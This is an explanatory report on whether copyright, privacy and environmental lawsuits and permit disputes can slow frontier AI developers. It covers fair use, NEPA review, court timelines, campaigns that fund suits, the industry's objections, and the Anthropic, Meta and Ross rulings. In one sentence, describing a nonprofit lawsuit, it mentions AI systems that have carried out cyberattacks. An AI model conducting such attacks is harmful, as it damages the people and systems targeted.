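# Can copyright, privacy and environmental lawsuits slow frontier AI?

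## How a lawsuit could slow an AI developer

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face lawsuits and regulators' orders under copyright, privacy and environmental law. Authors, publishers and musicians object to companies copying their work for training. Privacy regulators object to the use of personal information. Neighbors and environmental groups object to data centers and the power plants that supply them. Each of these laws governs something a developer needs, so some people hope, and others fear, that they will slow AI down, although no legislature wrote them to limit how capable an AI system may become.

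Lawsuits over AI and data centers are increasing. Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright suits that month in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*. Williams (2026) reported on November 5, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that US courts had still not settled whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. Environmental and land-use claims against data centers have spread widely enough that lawyers at Arnold & Porter surveyed them in Law360's *The Expanding Litigation Front Against The Data Center Boom*.

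### What a developer needs, and which law governs it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To build one, developers first gather training data, which is the text, images, sound and code the model learns from. They get it from the web, existing collections and owners who sell licenses. Copyright law applies because gathering the data involves copying it, and privacy law applies because much of the data describes real people.

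AI developers also need chips, the specialized processors that do the arithmetic. Copyright and privacy law hardly apply to them. Governments control chips mainly through export rules, and environmental law applies to the factories that make them, most of which are in East Asia.

The chips need buildings and a great deal of electricity. US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 4.4% of national consumption, and a Department of Energy study projected between 325 and 580 by 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). An operator can buy power from the local utility, contract with a particular plant, or generate its own on site. Most have so far relied on the utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). States and localities decide where most data centers can be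 built, and the power source determines which other permits a project needs. Gas turbines may need a permit under the Clean Air Act, and a nuclear plant needs a federal license, but no single federal requirement covers every project. A data center usually takes less time to build than a new power plant, so a dispute over the power supply can delay a data center that is otherwise ready.

During a training run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Developers have improved models largely through compute scaling, which means using more and more computing power to train and run them. Copyright, privacy and environmental laws can affect a training run through the data and electricity it uses, but they don't cap its size.

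Releasing a model exposes its developer to another set of legal claims. If the model reproduces a copyrighted article for a user, that may be a new infringement. A privacy regulator may bar the service from its territory, and consumer protection law applies to the company's promises. Release also generates revenue, some of which pays for the next model.

### Fair use

Most American disputes over training data turn on fair use, the defense that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* explains in plain terms:

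1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts look more kindly on nonprofit and educational copying. They also favor "transformative" uses, in which the copier makes something new that serves another purpose and does not take the original's place.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copying a novel or a song is harder to defend than copying a technical article. Unpublished work also gets more protection.
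3. The amount copied. A large portion weighs against the defense, though some courts have accepted the copying of entire works, and others have rejected the taking of a short passage because it was the heart of the work.
4. The effect on the market. Judges ask whether the copying displaces sales now, and whether it would do substantial harm if it became widespread.

AI developers commonly copy whole works for commercial use, so their defense relies on the purpose of the copying and on a lack of market harm. In the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, the companies say that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the publishers call this unlicensed copying and say its products compete with their own. The law sets no fixed number of words or pages that a person may copy. Each result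 depends on the facts of the case, so a developer that wins over one collection of books could lose over another.

### Environmental review

Some laws require an environmental review, a study of a project's environmental effects, before officials approve the project. The main US statute is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970. It applies to federal decisions, such as granting a permit or funding infrastructure. NEPA may therefore not apply to a data center on private land that needs no federal approval, although California and some other states have their own review laws.

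The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) describes three levels of study. Most federal actions need no detailed study because they fall into a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally has no significant effect. If the effects are uncertain or look minor, the agency writes an environmental assessment, which should take at most a year and 75 pages. If the effects are significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, with a target of two years and 150 to 300 pages. Agencies can extend these deadlines. They can also rely on a completed study instead of writing a new one, as the flowchart in the Council on Environmental Quality's *The NEPA Process* (2026) shows.

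NEPA's duty is procedural, so an agency that finds serious harm may still approve the project. In the Supreme Court's words, NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." Opponents who sue have to argue that the agency studied too little or followed the wrong steps. In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the grounds for these challenges, telling judges to defer to the agency and ask only whether it reasonably analyzed the project at hand. A successful challenge typically sends the agency back to do more work, after which it can approve the same project again, so opponents can mostly win only delay. Since 2023 the statute has also let a project's sponsor sue an agency that misses its deadlines, which gives developers a way to speed up the process.

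### Four ways a claim can act

A legal claim can stop an activity, destroy a product, cost money, or deter by uncertainty.

Stopping an activity usually takes an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) or a comparable order from a regulator. If a data center runs gas turbines without the required air permit, a judge can order the operator to switch them off. The chips those turbines powered then sit idle unless the operator finds other power.

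A more drastic remedy is to make a company destroy its model, which lawyers call model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. For example, if a company trained a face-recognition model on photographs it had no right to keep, a regulator may demand that it destroy the model as well, because deleting only the photographs would let the company keep what it made from them.

American courts usually remedy civil wrongs by awarding money. In copyright cases, plaintiffs can often claim statutory damages, an amount the law sets for each infringed work, without proving actual loss. The usual minimum is $750 per work. At that rate, a developer that unlawfully copied 100,000 eligible books would owe $75 million. Whether the payment slows the developer depends on how it would otherwise have used the money and how easily it can raise more.

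Lawsuits can deter a developer without a court judgment. A developer that cannot tell whether a collection of data is lawful to use may buy a license, leave the data out, or wait. In the first half of 2025 EFF, a digital rights group that thinks developers have the stronger fair use argument, wrote that developers were signing as many licensing deals as they could to head off future suits. It put the market for licensed training data at $2.5 billion and suspected that the existing suits were largely attempts to gain leverage in settlement talks. If that is right, many plaintiffs want to be paid, and a developer that pays them can keep training.

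### From complaint to appeal

A US civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and serves a copy on the defendant, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. The judge considers the allegations and leaves the evidence for later. EFF reports that at this stage in several early AI suits, multiple courts dismissed claims that developers had removed attribution information from works, while some ordinary infringement claims went ahead.

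Discovery follows, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In an AI case, the documents may include the training data, logs of what users typed, and engineers' messages to one another. Discovery is slow and expensive, and plaintiffs often learn from it what the developer copied.

Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without trial because no important fact is in dispute. If this does not end the case and the parties do not settle, the judge holds a final pretrial conference. The trial is before a judge alone or a jury, depending on what the parties want, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

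Very few federal civil cases reach trial. District courts closed 355,243 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,462 of them, or 0.4%, ended during trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. Excluding one Florida district that closed 148,428 cases, the share is about 0.7%. According to U.S. Courts, the rest generally end through a judge's order or a settlement.

The median federal civil case closed in 6.9 months in the year to June 30, 2026, but the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. Many of the AI copyright suits are in Northern California or Manhattan, where U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* and its companion tables for the other circuits put the median time to trial at 29.9 and 38.4 months. U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* gives a median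 of 11.5 more months for an appeal in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and 15.9 in the Second, which covers New York. Adding medians is imprecise, but a case that goes through both trial and appeal would take roughly three and a half years in California and four and a half in New York. Cases that skip trial finish sooner. Across all federal appeals that judges decided on the merits, including criminal ones, the median time from the first filing in the lower court to the final appellate opinion was 33.6 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*.

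The suits against OpenAI fit the slow end of this range. The Authors Guild filed its complaint in September 2023, and The New York Times followed in December. A dozen similar cases were brought together before one Manhattan judge in April 2025, and the parties asked for summary judgment in September 2026. When Hendrix was writing in November 2026, 38 months after the Guild's complaint, the judge had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and had not yet ruled on fair use.

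A developer can normally keep working while a lawsuit is pending. A plaintiff who wants it to stop sooner must win a preliminary injunction, which applies during the case, or a temporary restraining order, which is a shorter, emergency version. Without either order, the developer can train and retire several models before a court rules on the first. The ruling may still affect the newer models if the developer trained them on the same data.

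### Orders and permits

A regulator can act without an injured plaintiff, and its order can take effect before any court hears the dispute. European data protection authorities, for example, can ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. The company must often obey while it appeals, unless it obtains a stay, an order that suspends a decision or permit during a challenge. Such a ban applies only within the authority's territory. American agencies tend to negotiate, and many of their cases end in a consent order, in which the company accepts conditions without a trial.

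Officials can delay a project even earlier by taking their time over permits, since a developer may have to wait for an air permit before it builds a power plant. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* describes September 2025 guidance in which the Environmental Protection Agency gave developers more freedom to begin construction unrelated to emissions. Once officials grant a permit, opponents can challenge it in court, but it normally remains in force unless the court grants a stay. If an operator breaks the rules, they can also bring a citizen suit, which lets private parties enforce a public law such as the Clean Air Act.

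### What counts as a brake

A lawsuit or order slows an AI developer if it causes a measurable delay or leaves the developer with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. It is hard to establish what would otherwise have happened. If a data center opens six months late because its electrical transformers were delayed, a lawsuit during the same months did not slow the developer. A large settlement does not slow the developer either if it buys just as many chips afterwards. Losing training data does if the developer reaches a given level of capability later as a result.

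The size of a slowdown also depends on whether it is measured for a site, a company or the frontier as a whole. If four developers each had ten sites, all the same size, and a court closed one site for a year, that site would lose all its computing power. Its owner would lose a tenth, or less if it could rent some elsewhere. The four developers together would lose at most 2.5%, and much less if the idle chips were moved to another building.

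Permits, construction records and megawatts show fairly directly what happened at a site. A delay to a whole company is harder to establish, because its release dates and spending might have changed for other reasons. A delay to the frontier is harder still to establish, because a rival may release a comparable model on time, or a developer may build somewhere else. Developers already look for places where power is easy to get, and the Congressional Research Service warns that they could take new projects abroad if American power supply falls short. A copyright lawsuit could affect many developers at once, because an appeals court ruling against a common way of training would bind the lower courts in its circuit and threaten every developer that trains that way there, including those that no one has yet sued.

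## Three views of what lawsuits can do to AI development

Some campaigners hope for a copyright ruling that threatens many developers at once, and some defenders of the industry fear one. Both groups expect such a ruling to set AI development back. Others doubt that it will come in time to matter.

### Suing to slow AI down

The idea of using copyright as a brake predates ChatGPT. In the fall of 2022, when artists had begun to complain about OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, someone proposed on an online forum where people discuss AI safety that donors could pay for the artists' lawsuits. The reasoning went like this:

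1. Research on making AI safe needs time, and every gain in capability leaves less of it.
2. Developers train their models on large amounts of data that they have not licensed.
3. If the law made them license it, they would have much less data and their models would be less capable.
4. Artists who feel wronged could ask a court to impose that requirement, but lawsuits in the United States are expensive.
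5. A donor could pay, as the investor Peter Thiel paid for lawsuits against the news site Gawker. A well-funded suit would be more likely to set the precedent.

Readers found several weak points. Training might qualify as fair use, since each picture slightly adjusts a vast table of numbers in the model. Artists cannot claim copyright in a style, so they would have little basis to sue over imitation alone. The largest companies could afford to buy or commission data that small ones could not, and developers in other countries could ignore an American ruling. One reader also worried that a shortage of text and pictures would push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and needs much less copyrighted material.

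In mid-2023 Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research training program AI Safety Camp, sought money for a broader version of the idea on Manifund, a site where donors pick charitable projects. The request was titled *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*. Ellen argued that researchers had made little progress in a decade on controlling advanced AI, while companies had become very good at scaling it up. Ellen's view was that slower scaling would let researchers catch up or find out that control is impossible.

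Ellen preferred courts to new regulation for two reasons. Judges can already issue injunctions under existing law, without a new statute or treaty. Lawsuits also address specific harms to specific people, whereas rules about vaguely defined future risks leave companies room to keep scaling. Ellen also hoped that paying for other people's cases would win over artists and AI ethics researchers, many of whom distrusted the AI safety community.

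The plan's first target was data, because Ellen had counted more than 25 organizations already acting for people whose work or personal information developers had taken, and thought violations were fairly easy to establish, particularly in the European Union. The second was negligent uses of AI models, where liability is harder to establish. The third was pollution from chip factories and data centers, though Ellen expected it to take years before anyone brought those cases. The sums were small, with $40,000 for six months of Ellen's pay, then $45,000 to prepare a European copyright case and similar amounts for other work. Ellen thought the main danger was that a badly prepared case could lose and set a precedent that hurts every later plaintiff.

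One commenter on the Manifund page would rather have paid for a protest march. The commenter argued that safety researchers had gained influence by working with the companies, and that suing the companies would cause more conflict than it avoided. The commenter also asked whether Ellen really thought that copyright infringement and pollution were the risks that mattered. Ellen answered that companies treat lawsuits as ordinary business, and that years of cooperation had failed to prevent a race.

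Supporters of this approach compare it with the campaign against coal power, in which the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over one American coal plant after another on whatever violations it could find. A group that cares about carbon emissions has reason to back neighbors who object to a planned plant only because it would spoil their view, since their lawsuit delays the builder, adds to its expenses and may stop the project. But the neighbors will be satisfied if the plant is moved out of sight, and artists may be satisfied if AI developers pay them. Allies who joined for other reasons would then gain only the delay.

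Lawyers have since built organizations for this work. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard calls it the first impact-litigation nonprofit for safe AI, meaning it picks cases for the effect they could have beyond the parties. Much of its work so far has been lobbying state attorneys general and writing amicus briefs, in which outsiders advise a court. LASST says it helped persuade OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control when the company restructured.

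In mid-2026 LASST defended a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The developer xAI wants an appeals court to block the law. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), 28 scholars and civil society groups joined the brief defending it. LASST announced that its allies included entertainment trade associations, which is close to the alliance Ellen had wanted. The training-data summaries could also help copyright owners decide whom to sue.

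The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, has hired a legal strategist. According to the institute's staff profile *David Atkinson*, he studies how the law can give the democratic process more time to produce good AI regulation. He also leads Exhibit AI, a public tracker of lawsuits and regulatory actions. The tracker had more than 200 entries when the institute's *Dangerously close* introduced it, and was being expanded to cover the whole field. In November 2026 the institute reported that it had filed a brief in the New York Times case against OpenAI. This work differs somewhat from the 2022 plan, in which donors pay artists' lawyers to establish a licensing requirement.

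Four nonprofits have gone further and asked a court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Their evidence includes cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out and the companies' own warnings about what AI might do. The nonprofits allege both present and future harms, whereas Ellen had wanted to sue over present harms because future ones are hard to prove.

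### Protecting developers from the lawsuits

The copyright suits alarm people who want American developers to go faster. Baker (2025), a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued in *Anthropic’s Settlement Shows the U.S. Can’t Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* that the suits could make the United States lose its lead over China, and he called on President Trump to intervene. He wrote in September 2025, days after Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

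Baker thinks developers could never realistically have asked permission. Several parties may hold different rights in the same book, so a developer would have had to find and bargain with all of them, for millions of works. He mentions one AI company that was ready to spend $100 million on licenses before it concluded the plan was impractical.

Web pages are even harder to license. According to the R Street Institute's *Hollywood vs. Silicon Valley and the Future of America's AI Leadership*, language models use hundreds of billions of them, many with no clear owner. R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, accepts that voluntary deals can work with well-known sources such as the Associated Press, Reddit and Shutterstock. A developer can get a great deal of valuable material from each through a single contract. R Street does not think such deals can cover everything else.

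Even if a developer could find every owner, it would have to agree on a price with them. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle*, point out that there is no settled way to measure how much one source contributed to a model. Creators with very different work would also have to accept a single price for each use, and someone would have to set up a central body to issue the licenses. Hwang and Levine call such licensing "a practical impossibility" even for the richest companies. Levine works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, and Hwang is general counsel of the publishing platform Substack.

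A developer that cannot buy permission has to rely on fair use, and it risks enormous statutory damages if a court rejects that defense. Lawyers can combine many copyright owners' claims in one class action without proving what each owner lost. Baker argues that no company can ignore a claim larger than its own market value, however good its defense, so plaintiffs can extract settlements in the billions. He also expects courts to disagree and appeals to last into the 2030s. Meanwhile, developers would pay lawyers and plaintiffs money that could have gone into research.

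The Foundation for American Innovation had made a similar case a year earlier in *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI* (2024). It warned that one defeat in court would encourage many more suits, and that some developers would move to countries with friendlier laws, such as Japan and Israel. It expected small developers to suffer most, because they have less money for lawyers, fewer licensing deals and less data of their own, and might have to sell themselves to a larger company to survive. If a court ordered the destruction of an openly released model, the order would also hurt everyone who had built a product on it.

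That forecast is awkward for the campaigners, because the frontier developers they most want to slow are among the richest companies in the world. A licensing requirement that put start-ups out of business but had little effect on Google would not achieve the campaigners' aim, as some readers of the 2022 proposal had already noticed.

Those who want to head off the lawsuits disagree on how. Baker would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The president would order copyright owners to license their works to AI companies that work with the Defense Department, and a single forum in the executive branch would set the royalty. Baker guesses that an author loses "a couple of bucks" when someone downloads a pirated copy, compared with the $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay. He points to existing compulsory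 licenses, which let anyone use certain works at a rate fixed by the Copyright Royalty Board. Gardner (2025), in *Does Trump Need Spider-Man to Win the A.I. War?*, found the plan absurd and predicted that owners would sue the government under the Fifth Amendment, which bars it from taking private property without compensation.

The think tanks would rather have a clear statement that training is lawful. Levine (2025) asked Congress for one in March, in *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright*. Three months later, Hwang and Levine said a court ruling would be even better. R Street would not restrict training and would let courts punish outputs that copy a protected work. It also rejects market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works even when it copies nothing. R Street argues that copyright protects what an author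 wrote but does not guarantee a share of the market.

R Street opposes compulsory licensing, the core of Baker's plan, and so do Hwang and Levine. All three have a practical reason, which is that it would weaken the claim that licensing is impossible. That claim applies to bargaining with owners one at a time. If one tribunal could set one royalty for everyone, a developer could pay for its training data without tracking down each owner. Losing on fair use would then leave it with a bill, but with as much data as before. The 2022 campaigners also need licensing to be impossible, since their plan works only if developers end up with less data.

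The Trump administration has since taken the developers' side in court, without using Baker's method. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's fair use defense (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). The brief warned that limiting language model development by misreading fair use would hold back scientific progress and American prosperity (United States, 2026). It was apparently the government's first brief in any of the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), and the judge does not have to follow it.

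### Courts that arrive too late

In May 2026, Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that both the hopes and the fears about these lawsuits were probably misplaced. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argued that judges take so long to decide that they are losing the ability to decide freely. He makes this criticism even though he tends to hope that training will turn out to be fair use.

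He writes that everyone could see the main copyright questions by the end of 2022. By a count he cites, plaintiffs had since filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies, but the courts had settled very little. Some cases stalled over which court should hear them, and others grew as plaintiffs and defendants added new parties and issues. In others, the judge postponed the important questions until the parties had exchanged more evidence.

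His main example is the New York Times suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The docket, the court's numbered list of filings and orders, had more than 1,300 entries when he wrote. In the first months of 2026 it grew from entry 1,082, a request for logs from Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, a letter about the deposition of an expert. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

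The Justice Department's September 1 brief was entry 1,682 on the case's docket, and three days later OpenAI filed memoranda answering the Times and the Authors Guild, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In October the court granted OpenAI's motion over a study whose funding the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. The fair use question was still open in November.

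Wilf-Townsend thinks the delay also changes the likely ruling. While a judge waits, businesses adopt AI and investors put money into it on the assumption that training is lawful, creating what lawyers call reliance interests. By his comparison, the amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 would rank 25th in the world among countries' economic output, between Sweden and Argentina. Fair use is flexible enough that a judge could write a plausible opinion for either side. He argues that few judges will choose the one that might wreck an industry of that size, and that each year of waiting makes that choice harder. He also expects the Supreme Court to stay out of the dispute for as long as it can.

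This is a prediction about how judges behave, and few rulings have tested it. The ruling that has cost a developer the most fits the prediction well. Judge William Alsup let authors pursue Anthropic for downloading pirated books but found the training itself to be fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria's opinion in a case against Meta fits less well. After developers had already invested heavily, he wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances", which Baker reports with alarm. But Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, so his opinion did not oblige anyone to stop training or to pay.

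The argument also does not apply to every kind of lawsuit. A judge who would hesitate to outlaw the way an entire industry trains its models may be willing to stop construction at one site. Batt (2026), in *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*, reports that a county court in Minnesota issued a temporary restraining order against the construction of a data center of more than 100 acres in May 2026, when Wilf-Townsend was writing. Batt, who works for the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, sees litigation as an increasingly important tool for opponents of data centers.

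Delay can also hold AI back. Uncertainty tends to preserve whatever people are already doing, so developers already training on copyrighted work continue. But a hospital that has not yet adopted AI does not know how much liability it would face if an AI tool contributed to a patient's injury, and Wilf-Townsend thinks it may sensibly avoid such tools in some areas until the rules are clearer. That restrains the use of AI, but would slow frontier development only indirectly, for example if developers earned less and so had less to spend on the next model.

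In his second example, slow courts could have hurt a developer. When the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company quickly won a preliminary injunction. Without the injunction, it might have kept the label for years while the case went on. He concludes that nobody can tell in advance whom a slow court will help. He therefore thinks legislators who want clear rules for AI should not leave them to private lawsuits. He suggests rules written and enforced by agencies, explicit safe harbors, independent auditors and faster court procedures.

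### The facts in dispute

All three camps think a ruling against training would do serious damage. Even Wilf-Townsend says that if training on copyrighted data is not fair use, developers might be unable to keep building models from huge collections of text. But he thinks judges are unlikely to rule that way, and less likely the longer they wait, while the campaigners and the industry's defenders treat such a ruling as a real possibility.

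It is also unclear what a winning plaintiff would get. Ellen's plan depends on injunctions, but others in the AI safety community expected courts to award only money, which large technology companies have paid many times before. The industry's defenders worry about both. In *Comment on Request for Information*, sent to the government while it was preparing the AI Action Plan, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation counted 39 open cases in which copyright owners sought damages and also wanted data sets destroyed and models retrained.

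Baker thought that settlements in the billions would be enough to dampen the pursuit of breakthroughs. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement in the second half of 2025, and its annualized revenue rose from $4 billion to $9 billion over the same six months, by Wilf-Townsend's figures. The settlement did not stop the company from growing, though without it Anthropic might have grown faster or spent more on research. The same settlement might have put a smaller developer out of business.

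The camps also disagree about the effect of leaving these lawsuits unresolved for years. Hwang and Levine expect a chilling effect on the industry. Wilf-Townsend sees developers training on copyrighted material "without any obvious negative effects from the uncertainty". Rising investment supports his view, but it doesn't show what developers would have done if the law had been clear. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer left out useful data or delayed a model's release because its lawyers were worried.

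The arguments about fair use, licensing and reliance have almost no bearing on lawsuits over data centers' turbines, water and land. The effect of those suits depends on whether a developer that loses one site can get the same computing power somewhere else.

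## Whether courts will hold that training on copyrighted work is unlawful

By July 2026, American judges had decided three cases on whether training AI on copyrighted work is unlawful, according to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah. Anthropic and Meta won theirs. Ross Intelligence, a small legal research company, lost, and an appeals court upheld that result in September. Only the Anthropic and Meta decisions concern generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound and includes every frontier model. Many more cases are pending, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 suits on August 29.

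### Two rulings in California

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Later it bought and scanned millions of printed books, then threw away the paper copies. It kept the files in a permanent central library and trained its Claude models on books from that library.

On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on each of these uses separately. He held that the training was fair use because it used the books to produce something different, and because the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But he did not excuse the piracy, writing that "Anthropic had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library" (quoted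 in BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that the claims over those copies were still headed for trial. Anthropic later settled them.

A developer can comply with Alsup's ruling and still train on the same books by buying used paperbacks for a few dollars each and scanning them, as Anthropic did. A rule against piracy therefore only adds expense and some months of scanning. However, developers can't rely on the part of the ruling that favors them, because a trial judge's decision binds only the parties to the case, and the settlement ended this case before the Ninth Circuit could review it.

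Two days later, in the same district, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued Meta over its Llama models, which it had trained partly on pirated books. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he put more weight on the fourth fair use factor, market harm. He considered three ways training might cause it.

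The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books. Chhabria rejected this because Meta's expert had tried to make the model do so and never got more than about 50 words from any book. The authors also argued that they had lost the fees Meta would have paid for a license. He rejected this as circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, and if a lost fee always counted as harm, no copying could ever be fair.

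The third kind of harm was market dilution, and Chhabria thought authors could often win on it. He gave the example of biographies, which a model can write in any number once it has been trained on existing ones. Readers would still buy Robert Caro's volumes on Lyndon Johnson, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose sales, and fewer people would write them. The thirteen authors had barely raised this argument and had offered no real evidence of lost sales, so Meta won. Contreras summarizes the decision as saying that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won "due to poor lawyering".

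The two judges disagreed openly. Alsup had compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write also produces more competing books. Chhabria thought this was a bad comparison, because a child does not turn out thousands of competing works at almost no cost. They also disagreed about piracy. Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading a pirated copy of a book it could have bought, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads partly by their purpose, which was training.

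Dilution matters more to the pace of AI than either of the arguments that Chhabria rejected. A developer can stop a model from reciting books by filtering its output, but filtering can't prevent dilution, because the harm comes from new text that copies nobody. The developer would have to license the books or leave them out of the training data. General-purpose models are also the most exposed, because they can write in every genre.

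The dilution theory has some support in the statute, which requires judges to consider the effect on the "potential market for or value of" the copied work and does not limit that effect to substitution by copies. But judges have traditionally asked whether readers will take the copy instead of the original. Copyright has never protected an author from a rival who writes a different book on the same subject, and a developer could also argue that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text would flood the market too. To win on dilution, an author would have to prove lost sales and show that training on protected books caused them, rather than AI writing in general. Nobody has yet done that in a case that reached judgment.

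Chhabria's finding that Llama could not recite the books may not hold for other books and models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) tested for memorization, which means that a model has stored training text and can reproduce it nearly word for word. The test calculated how likely a model was to complete overlapping passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's larger models, was more likely than not to complete passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, the share was 0.13%. Memorization seems to depend heavily on how often a text appears online, so J. K. Rowling would have a much stronger claim than most authors who have sued.

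Chhabria, the judge most sympathetic to authors on the law, did not expect the law to hold back AI. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He reasoned that the companies expect to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, so if they need the books as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them.

His ruling covers only the thirteen plaintiffs, so other authors can sue Meta over the same training with better evidence, and book publishers have since done so. Contreras reports that nobody took an early appeal on fair use and that the court had scheduled a trial on other issues.

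### The first appeal

The founders of Ross Intelligence wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain language and get back the relevant passage of a judicial opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but the software also needed examples of which passages answer which questions. The best existing source was Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of each legal point in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it came from.

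Ross asked to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. LegalEase's staff used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and the passages marked "great" were most often those Westlaw had already linked to those headnotes.

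Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross announced that December that it would close, and it shut down at the end of January 2021. Its founders said the lawsuit had left them unable to raise more money. No court ruled against Ross until four years later. This is the clearest example of a copyright suit stopping an AI company, and the expense and uncertainty of the case were enough to stop it. But Ross was a start-up that depended on its next round of investment. Investors have kept funding Anthropic and OpenAI despite the suits against them.

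In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide whether Ross's copying was fair use. He reversed himself on February 11, 2025, holding that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and had no fair use defense. He found that Ross had hurt both Westlaw's research business and Thomson Reuters's ability to sell its data for training (Skadden, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025).

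The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his decision on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges found that the headnotes deserved protection because editors had to choose what to include and how to word it. Ross's executives hoped their service would replace Westlaw, its advertisements compared the two, and some law firms switched. Ross argued that users never saw the headnotes because the software used them only in training, but the judges treated training as an intermediate step toward a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

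The court took a more generous view of the owner's licensing rights than either California judge had. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, it found that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI was "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters already trained its own products on the headnotes, and the judges did not think the lack of outside customers disproved the market. Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. That goes too far, because judges weigh all four fair use factors together, and in this case the defendant was also a direct rival taking Westlaw's customers.

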